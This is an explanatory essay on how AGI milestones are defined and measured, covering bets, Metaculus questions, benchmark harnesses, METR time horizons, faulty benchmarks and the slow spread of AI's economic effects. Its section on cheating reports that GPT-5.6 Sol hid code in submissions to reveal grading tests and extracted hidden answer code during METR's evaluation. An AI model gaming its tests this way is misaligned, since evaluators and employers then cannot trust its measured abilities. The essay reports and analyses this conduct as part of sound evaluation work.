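Gary Marcus first offered a bet on AGI to Elon Musk, who had predicted it would arrive by 2029. Under the terms published in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong about* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022), an AI had to do three of five tasks. Musk had not replied when the article appeared. In December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they dropped the task of cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, kept the other four and added six. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027.

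An ordinary adult might manage four of the tasks: following a new film, answering questions about a new novel, writing accurate obituaries and learning a new video game. Two need an expert: writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The last four are at the limit of human ability: writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, making a Nobel-calibre discovery, and translating mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

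To reach eight successes, a system must complete at least two of the last four tasks. Even if it can translate proofs, it must also write an outstanding book or screenplay or make a great discovery. Marcus and Brundage reasonably agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. But failing to reach eight would be poor evidence against AGI as most people define it, since an AI could match a capable professional in every field and still fall short. When Marcus and Brundage published the terms, one reader similarly complained that three of the tasks verge on superintelligence.

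Marcus and Brundage also had to allow for tasks that nobody tries because there is no money in them. They ask whether such a task is feasible at modest cost (about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work), even if no system has done it. Developers' lack of interest therefore doesn't count against AI, but the judges have to estimate the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

Marcus and Brundage must both accept the judges, who have broad discretion and will need it to interpret terms such as "Pulitzer-calibre". The proof task leaves less to their discretion. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage added a 20-paper test that the AI passes only if it succeeds on every paper, though the judges keep the final say. A system that translates 95 per cent of such papers correctly would pass only 36 per cent of the time.

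Brundage would give $20,000 to charity if he lost, and Marcus would give $2,000 if he lost, so Brundage breaks even if his chance of winning is ten elevenths, or 91 per cent. But both men have promised to donate their sums whoever wins. The result therefore only decides who chooses the charities, and the odds are weaker evidence of their beliefs than they would be in a cash bet. In January 2025 the 54 people who answered a Metaculus question on who would win the bet gave Brundage a 17 per cent chance, but that was long before the models of 2026. The bet remains open, and GPT-6 Astra's results will count only if the judging panel accepts them. The panel may take months after the deadline to rule.

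### Metaculus's bundles of tests

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI that require a single system to pass several unrelated tests. The first asks about "weakly general" AI and has four conditions:

1. Pass a Turing test equivalent to the one for the Loebner Prize's silver medal.
2. Do well on Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun refers to. In "the cup doesn't fit in the box because it is too small", for example, "it" is the box.
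3. Score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam.
4. Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The conditions for "general" AI are harder, and the Manifold prediction market *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly* reproduces them. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges ask difficult questions and can send images and sound. It must control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from the instructions. It must average 90 per cent on a large set of exam-style questions, with at least 75 per cent in every subject, and solve 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

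Both questions were still open in October 2026. The median forecast on Metaculus was 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI (about 1,800 forecasters) and 8 November 2030 for general AI (about 1,900). The forecast for weakly general AI included a 25% chance that it would arrive before 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. Some forecasters may think a qualifying system already exists, or may not have updated old answers.

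Requiring a bundle of tasks rules out narrow systems, because a program that only plays Atari games can't sit an exam. It also means that the milestone isn't reached until a system can do all the tasks, so one that could do every office job but couldn't assemble the car would fail.

### How written standards go wrong

A test can disappear before anyone passes it. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* calls the prize's test the hardest of the four conditions for weakly general AI, because it is the only one in which judges try to catch the machine out. But the organisers last held the contest in 2019, in a format without judges. Metaculus closed its 2021 question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI*, as "ambiguous" within five weeks of opening, so the forecasters never learned whether they were right. Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts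 among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting, because nobody can check forecasters' accuracy without them. The question about weakly general AI can still be settled because it accepts an equivalent test, but people have to agree on what is equivalent.

A component of a standard can also stop measuring what it was chosen to measure. Winograd schemas looked like a test of common sense until language models learned to solve them without being reliable at much else. *Metacalculus Bet Update* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports a tally by Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, in which GPT-3 had met the Winograd condition, GPT-4 the SAT condition and GPT-4.5 the Turing test condition. GPT-3 came out in 2020, and hardly anyone would now call it generally intelligent.

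Mollick's tally doesn't show that most of the milestone has been reached, because it combines results from three different models and the question requires one system to do everything. It's also doubtful that the Turing test result is equivalent to the silver medal, since interrogators in the GPT-4.5 games mostly made small talk.

A system could also meet a threshold without having the capability it was meant to test. *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would* describes how a developer could do this by training an existing language model further on SAT questions, pronoun puzzles and the Atari game. The result would be a single system that could explain its answers, as the rules require, but it would be no more general than before and might be worse at other tasks. Drawing the tasks at random after developers have submitted their systems would make this much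 harder. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, only seven traders took part, and they put the chance that something short of AGI will also meet the stronger question's criteria at 76 per cent.

Finally, nobody may have a reason to run the test. Only the Atari game remained on Mollick's list, and a developer has little to gain from giving its best model 100 hours of practice at a game from the 1980s. An unmet condition may then mean only that nobody has tried. The Kurzweil–Kapor rules solve this by scheduling a session, and Marcus and Brundage solve it by asking whether a task is feasible. Metaculus's stronger question accepts a "confident credible statement" from the developer in place of a demonstration, which avoids the work of running a test but relies on a party with a stake in the answer.

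### Settling a milestone by vote

When no test seems adequate, a panel can decide. For Metaculus's stronger question, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author can settle the answer by majority vote. The Forecasting Research Institute makes the vote itself the criterion. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it asked its expert panel how likely it was that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median answer was 80 per cent. Its definition of AGI is demanding, since AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

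A vote can always produce an answer. Panelists can consider evidence that nobody foresaw, ignore a benchmark that developers have trained on, and notice when a system meets the wording of a rule but not its purpose. A vote is also the right way to test a forecast about opinion, such as Turing's prediction about how educated people would talk.

A panel vote shows what certain people believed on a certain date, not whether a system has the abilities in the definition. The result depends on who votes. If 45 of 100 panelists agree that AGI exists, replacing ten sceptics with ten believers produces a majority without any change in AI. A vote also leaves disagreements between panelists unresolved. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risks.

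People who use a vote can reduce these problems by choosing the panel and the definition in advance, and by asking panelists to rule on each part of the definition and explain why. If a majority says yes, critics can then see whether the panelists found that AI outperforms leading professionals in every occupation, or were impressed by its programming ability and assumed it did as well in other occupations.

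## Measuring what a system can do at release

People who settle bets or vote on AI milestones need measurements of the system. Two honest testers can get very different results from the same model, because its score depends on the harness, the success rate they require, how they treat cheating by the model, whether the tasks are sound, and how much time and money they allow.

### One model, two harnesses

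ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version of Chollet's puzzle benchmark, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore before making a plan. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that people can solve all of the games. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public before the launch. Its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who finished. A system's score depends on both whether it finishes and how many actions it needs.

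Although people can solve every game, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

In September 2026 ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent, from the same set of games but different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and used compaction, which condenses a long conversation into a summary the model can continue from.

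OpenAI explained in July that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game from scratch each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

The table gives Astra's scores at each setting for reasoning effort, with costs rounded to the nearest $1,000.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
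|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is nearly as wide when both harnesses run at maximum effort. Astra did better with its memory intact and no extra reasoning than at maximum effort without that memory, and it cost less to run.

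The 62.7 per cent score is the better one for comparing Astra with other models, because the Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. The 99.9 per cent score shows what Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI built for it. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, which Astra did not fully do. This requirement is debatable, because human players, unlike models in that harness, can remember their reasoning between moves.

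Comparing scores from the two harnesses is misleading. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3" with 99.9 per cent. Many reports contrasted that figure with the 7.8 per cent scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. But *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article by the technology news site TNW, points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement on Sol.

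ARC Prize ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols. ARC Prize treats this as a result for the model and its tools together, because the human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

### How reliable the system has to be

A game score doesn't tell an employer how much work to hand over. For that purpose, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper from the non-profit evaluator METR, proposed the time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model is likely to complete at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

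1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it relies on estimates instead.
2. The model attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times, up to a limit on time and text.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, and the 80 per cent horizon is where it crosses 80.

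The curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a guide from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains. It can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is one half. At 80 per cent, (t / h)^b must equal one quarter, so the 80 per cent horizon is h / 4^(1/b).

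This calculation requires a value for b. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong post, gives METR's original horizon estimates for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. The first is about 5.5 times the second, so b is about 0.8. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, has a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours. If its curve is as steep as GPT-5's, its 80 per cent horizon is 16 divided by 5.5, or about 3 hours, which agrees with METR's figure.

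The 16-hour figure is only a lower bound, because METR considers measurements above that length unreliable with the tasks it was using. If the true figure were 32 hours, the same slope as GPT-5's would give an 80 per cent horizon of nearly 6 hours. The published 80 per cent horizon is 3 hours, so Mythos's success rate would have to fall more gradually than GPT-5's as tasks get longer. The 3-hour figure is more reliable than the 16-hour one because METR had plenty of tasks around that length.

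"A 16-hour model" and "a 3-hour model" can therefore describe the same system. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends using the 80 per cent horizon to decide how much work an agent can do without review. Even that rate is low for many purposes. If each of ten independent tasks has an 80 per cent chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is about 11 per cent. Extending the same curve to 99 per cent would shrink a 16-hour horizon to under four minutes, but METR doesn't publish such figures. It would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

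The hours measure the difficulty of a task, though people often misread them as the time an AI can work on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times come from people new to the project. A programmer who knows the code may need far less time for the same job, so a 2-hour horizon doesn't cover everything an experienced employee does in two hours.

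The estimates are also imprecise. Metavert gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. An estimate can also change even if the model stays the same. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models in January after enlarging its set of tasks, and most of the new figures fell within the old intervals. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.

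### Whether cheating counts as failure

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure what GPT-5.6 Sol could do and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same type of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In some runs, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade it. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

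METR calculated the 50 per cent horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos, and that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five working years.

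METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. The highest is far above the 16 hours that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Discarding the suspect attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The lowest depends on how well the testers detected cheating, and METR believes its prompts and the wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

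The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a model's success rate. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task, succeeds honestly in two, fails honestly in four and cheats in four. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 33 per cent if the tester discards those attempts and 60 per cent if cheating counts as success. Discarding them is fair only if the model, had it not cheated, would have succeeded in them about as often as in its honest attempts. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding them overstates its ability.

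Counting cheating as failure is the right default for an employer, who wants the work done and not just a passed test. But it can underestimate what the model could have done within the rules. A security team may want to count exploits separately, because the ability to find them matters to its work.

METR still judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend. It worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

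### Faulty tasks

Faulty questions can produce a wrong score even when the model is honest and the harness is suitable. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of coding ability, contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model receives a description of a bug and has to fix the code, and hidden tests check the result. Engineers reviewed the problems in 2024 to remove bad ones.

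OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had often failed to solve, which made up 27.6 per cent of the set. At least 59.4 per cent of them had serious faults, most commonly tests that required details the problem description never mentioned. In one case the tests required a function called "get_annotation", so they rejected correct solutions that used any other name.

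The 59.4 per cent applies to the hard problems that OpenAI chose to audit. That is 82 faulty problems, or about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, though the 362 problems OpenAI did not audit may also have faults. If no model could solve the 82 honestly, the highest fair score would be about 84 per cent. The best published score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and this apparent slowdown may have been due as much to the test as to the models.

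Some models had also seen the answers. The problems and their solutions are public, and OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce parts of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning referred to the release notes that described the required change. Overly strict tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, so adding a fixed number of points can't correct a score.

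OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30 per cent of these tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. An automated process with a final human check found 200 broken tasks (27.4 per cent), while experienced engineers found 249 (34.1 per cent).

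The best score, 80.3 per cent, means that the model passed about 587 tasks. Even if it passed all 482 tasks that the engineers did not mark as broken, it must also have passed at least 105 that they did. Some tests were so weak that incomplete solutions could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

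A benchmark can contain many errors even when experts write the questions and the questions are unpublished. Professional mathematicians wrote and checked the problems in FrontierMath, whose hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level mathematics. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, once estimated from a second review of a sample that about one problem in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the final share at 42 per cent. Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12.

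Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the original 50 problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4. If the recorded answers to all 19 were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would have scored only 62 per cent. The 98 per cent that OpenAI reports for Astra is on the corrected set, so it isn't comparable with older scores on the original set. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* relays Epoch's finding that the correction raised scores but left the models in broadly the same order. A flawed benchmark may therefore still show which model is better, even when it can't show whether any of them has reached a threshold. Epoch discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems.

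Even a perfectly clean benchmark has no natural unit. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that one extra point may represent different amounts of ability at different places on the scale. Astra scored eight times as high as Sol on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness, but that doesn't mean Astra is eight times as capable.

### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring, which few jobs have. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates that agents at the company completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. The estimated success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs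 but 25 per cent for writing some kinds of code.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of the real research tasks an AI can do. The gap is large, since METR's 50 per cent horizons had reached at least 16 hours by the spring. But part of the gap may arise because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes newcomers, and a task that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours might take a newcomer several days. Naam is right that employers can't treat benchmark hours as hours of their own staff's work, but the figures don't show how much of the gap is due to the messiness of real work.

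METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This account is second-hand, and the working-week figure is hard to interpret without a success rate.

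For the same update, METR also tested models' judgement. It asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The tasks on which progress is easiest to measure are often those on which developers can train a model automatically, so a time horizon based on them may be weak evidence of how well models do work that requires judgement.

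### Time, money and attempts

Testers also have to decide how long a model can work on each problem. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI allows a model a million tokens (small units of text) per problem and makes it answer once it has used 660,000. A model that would have found the solution after two million gets no credit. The limit keeps comparisons fair, but it means the score measures what a model can do within that limit.

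The budget matters even more for problems that nobody has solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five AI systems $300 per problem to settle 68 open questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A solution had to be a proof that a computer could check. Astra solved two of them, or 3 per cent. This is compatible with its 98 per cent on Tier 4, because the Tier 4 problems already had known answers. A research group willing to spend $30,000 on a single problem can't tell from this result how Astra would do.

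One way to spend more on a task is to let the model attempt it several times. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of success each time, it has a 67 per cent chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. Extra attempts help only when someone can recognise the right answer, and real attempts are seldom independent. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, so repeating the attempt would have made a difference mainly on the remaining third.

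Spending more doesn't always improve the result. On ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness, Astra's best score also cost the least. Across the games Astra solved in both harnesses, its runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster in the Provider Adapter harness than in the Standard one.

### Gains after release

A model's measured ability can rise after release even if the model itself doesn't change. In July 2026 OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with about a sixth as much output. Treating the original score as the model's limit would have understated its ability on these games by a factor of nearly three.

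OpenAI had an interest in the higher score, but it already used those settings in its own products. Customers may have had access to this ability from the start, even though it was measured later. A better harness can also add ability. OpenAI updated its coding software alongside Astra, and says the new software and model together complete computer tasks 1.9 times as fast as Sol did.

A claim about OpenAI's "Astra" is already ambiguous without a version number, because the company launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, less than 11 weeks after it began to release GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports OpenAI's claim that the new version scored 5.2 percentage points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

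Independent testers can't keep up with every release. METR needs at least one to two weeks to run its evaluation and skips some models. On the day of release, the public may have only the developer's own figures, measured with a harness the developer chose.

### What a usable claim states

A capability claim that somebody else can check has to state:

- the version of the model, its settings and the date of the test;
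- the harness, including any tools and memory;
- the tasks, who checked them and how many are known to be faulty;
- the people in the comparison and the conditions they worked under;
- the success rate, with its margin of error, and how the testers treated cheating;
- the limits on time, money and attempts;
- who ran the test, who paid for it and who could block publication.

In September 2026, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort on its semi-private games. Astra scored 99.9 per cent, at a cost of $18,817, in a harness that preserved its reasoning. In the harness that ARC Prize uses to compare all developers' models, its best score was 62.7 per cent. A usable claim about Astra's performance should include these details, most of which are missing from "Astra saturates ARC-AGI-3".

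## Predicting public effects from ability at release

GPT-6 Astra's scores on a set of puzzles, even if reported in full, don't show whether the system will put anyone out of work or help a firm produce more. Predicting that requires knowing what happens between a system's release and a change in people's lives. Narayanan and Kapoor think so much happens in between that nobody can make the prediction on the day of release.

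### The argument from diffusion

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms and households, with the changes in products, skills and rules that its use requires. The argument in *AGI is not a milestone* has five steps:

1. AI changes the economy only when people adopt it across many industries.
2. Adoption depends on other changes. Somebody has to develop useful products, train workers, reorganise firms and settle the laws and norms for using AI.
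3. People make these changes at the speed of human institutions, however fast the technology improves.
4. When a developer releases a system, people have yet to make most of these changes, so the system's effects are still undetermined.
5. AGI matters because of the effects people expect from it. Anyone who calls a system AGI can therefore do so meaningfully only in retrospect.

To illustrate the second step, the essay says that inventing steam power was not enough to give the Roman Empire an industrial revolution.

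The first step is true of economic growth, but some effects don't need wide adoption, such as faster AI research inside laboratories, attacks on computer systems and movements in share prices. The fourth step is weaker than it seems, because an effect can be undetermined and still be predictable. A publisher can't know who will buy a new novel but can forecast how well it will sell from sales of the author's earlier books. If systems of similar ability usually had similar effects, a forecaster could do the same for AI. The argument alone doesn't show whether they do, so that has to be checked against evidence.

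The fifth step holds only if people define AGI by its effects. Morris and colleagues leave deployment out of their definition, so a tester who uses it can judge on release day whether a system is AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that nobody can tell from this judgment what effects to expect. Whether that is true again depends on how well ability predicts effects.

### Electricity, computers and the J-curve

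Narayanan and Kapoor support the third step by pointing out that electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread through society after the main technical advances.

The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known account of the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Power stations began selling electricity in London and New York in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about two more decades to reach half, and the large gains in factory productivity came in the 1920s.

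David explains the delay by the design of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Many owners first used an electric motor to turn the same shaft, which changed little. The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up cheaper single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Getting these gains meant building a new factory, which few owners would do while the old one was still profitable.

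Computers followed a similar course. The economist Robert Solow said in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe another reason for the delay in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a firm of 100 people assigns ten of them to redesign its work around a new technology. The firm sells 10 per cent less that year, and measured productivity falls, because statisticians count the ten people's wages but not the new procedures they create. When the procedures start to pay off, measured productivity rises by more than the technology alone would explain, because statisticians never counted the earlier investment. A graph of measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J.

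The J-curve makes early statistics hard to use as evidence for or against a technology's usefulness. Flat productivity two years after a release could mean that the technology is of little use, or that it is very useful and firms are still installing it.

History is good evidence that a technology's large effects can come after a delay, but weaker evidence about how long AI's delay will be. Electricity required wires, motors and new buildings, while a new AI model reaches people through phones and computers they already own. The historical examples are also all technologies that succeeded, so they can't show that AI's effects will be small or that slow effects will eventually become large.

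### ChatGPT and its chat interface

The launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 comes close to a natural experiment on whether ability alone drives adoption. OpenAI had let developers build products on GPT-3 since 2020 and on GPT-3.5 models during 2022, but few other people had used these models directly. ChatGPT was a GPT-3.5 model with extra training for dialogue, on a free web page where anyone could type a question. A million people signed up within five days, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users in January 2023.

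Someone who tested the developers' models in autumn 2022, before ChatGPT's release, would have found much of ChatGPT's ability and might have predicted another year of slow growth. OpenAI itself described ChatGPT as a "research preview".

The comparison isn't clean, because the interface, the price and the training for dialogue all changed at once. If that training counts as an increase in capability, part of the success can be attributed to capability. A good interface wasn't enough either, since Meta's BlenderBot 3, a free web chatbot released to Americans in August 2022, never attracted a comparable audience. The most reasonable conclusion is that a certain level of ability was necessary and that the product determined when the technology reached a mass audience.

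### GPT-2 and a forecast of harm

Three years earlier OpenAI had made the opposite mistake. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs, but withheld the full version. *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and phishing. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

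The forecast about GPT-2's ability was reasonable. In a survey by researchers working with OpenAI, people gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10. But to cause harm, a propagandist also needs an audience, and in 2019 could already hire people to write cheaply. GPT-2's text often drifted off topic, and running the model took some programming skill.

The delay could have prevented some misuse, but it is unlikely to explain the whole result. Other people had reproduced similar models before November, and no wave of misuse became apparent after the full release. People may also have missed some misuse, since nobody can reliably tell who wrote a short text.

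The effect OpenAI feared came about four years later than it expected, from better models than the one it had worried about, in products that were easier to use. In May 2023 the ratings company NewsGuard reported 49 news websites that seemed to be written mostly by AI, and its later counts exceeded a thousand.

OpenAI greatly overestimated the public effect of GPT-2 and greatly underestimated that of ChatGPT. A forecaster therefore can't correct for such errors by making every prediction more cautious or bolder.

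### From code to software that people use

Software is the best field for tracing how AI ability affects the public, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record each stage of the work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The table shows how much each measure of output grew after developers adopted three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task.

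| Measure of output | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

People usually quote the study's 180 per cent rise in commits (the multiple of 2.8), but releases rose by only 30 per cent.

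To estimate AI's effect, the economists matched each adopter with a similar developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. They used the earlier year because many developers working in the same week as the adopter might have been using AI privately. Both developers in a pair had to be active at the time and have worked at a similar rate over the previous 12 weeks. The economists also applied the method to coding tools without AI, to check that it did not produce large effects whenever somebody tried a new tool. These checks make the results more credible, but the developers still chose when to adopt. Somebody might adopt AI because they are about to start a big project, and the method would then count some of the project's extra work as an effect of AI.

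Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to weak links. When a product needs several kinds of work, the slowest limits total output, and people still have to review code and prepare it for release. The elasticity of substitution measures how well one input can make up for a shortage of another. It is zero for left and right shoes, because an extra left shoe can't replace a missing right one. In the study, the estimated elasticity between AI output at one stage and human effort at the next is 0.25, so each is a poor substitute for the other.

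For a single stage with two equally important inputs, an elasticity of 0.25 gives the formula

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code, H is the human effort of reviewing and finishing it, and Y is the finished output. All three start at 1. If X doubles and H stays the same, Y rises by 21 per cent. If X grows without limit, Y rises by only 26 per cent. If both double, Y doubles. The equal weights are an assumption made for simplicity, and the model in the study has several stages, with AI helping at more than one. But the calculation shows why a forecaster who knows only how fast AI writes code can't work out how much software will reach the public.

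The economists also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen sharply on two of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen on any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data can't separate these explanations. Total use is also hard to raise, because people have limited time to spend on apps.

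The marketplace figures are monthly totals with no comparison group, so they are weaker evidence about cause and effect than the study of developers. They also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit could be.

### A company that tried to double its output

One company's records give an example of how long such gains take. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 of the firm's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09.

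AI may have caused only part of the increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This gave a main estimate of 46 per cent more pull requests. Only about 12 per cent came when a developer first adopted AI, and the rest built up with use. Two stricter methods gave average gains after adoption of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. They are confident that AI raised output, but not about how much.

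The developers had been given a target, but they probably didn't deliberately pad their output to reach it, for example by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and bug fixes and new features increased faster than routine maintenance. These figures don't measure how much the extra code was worth.

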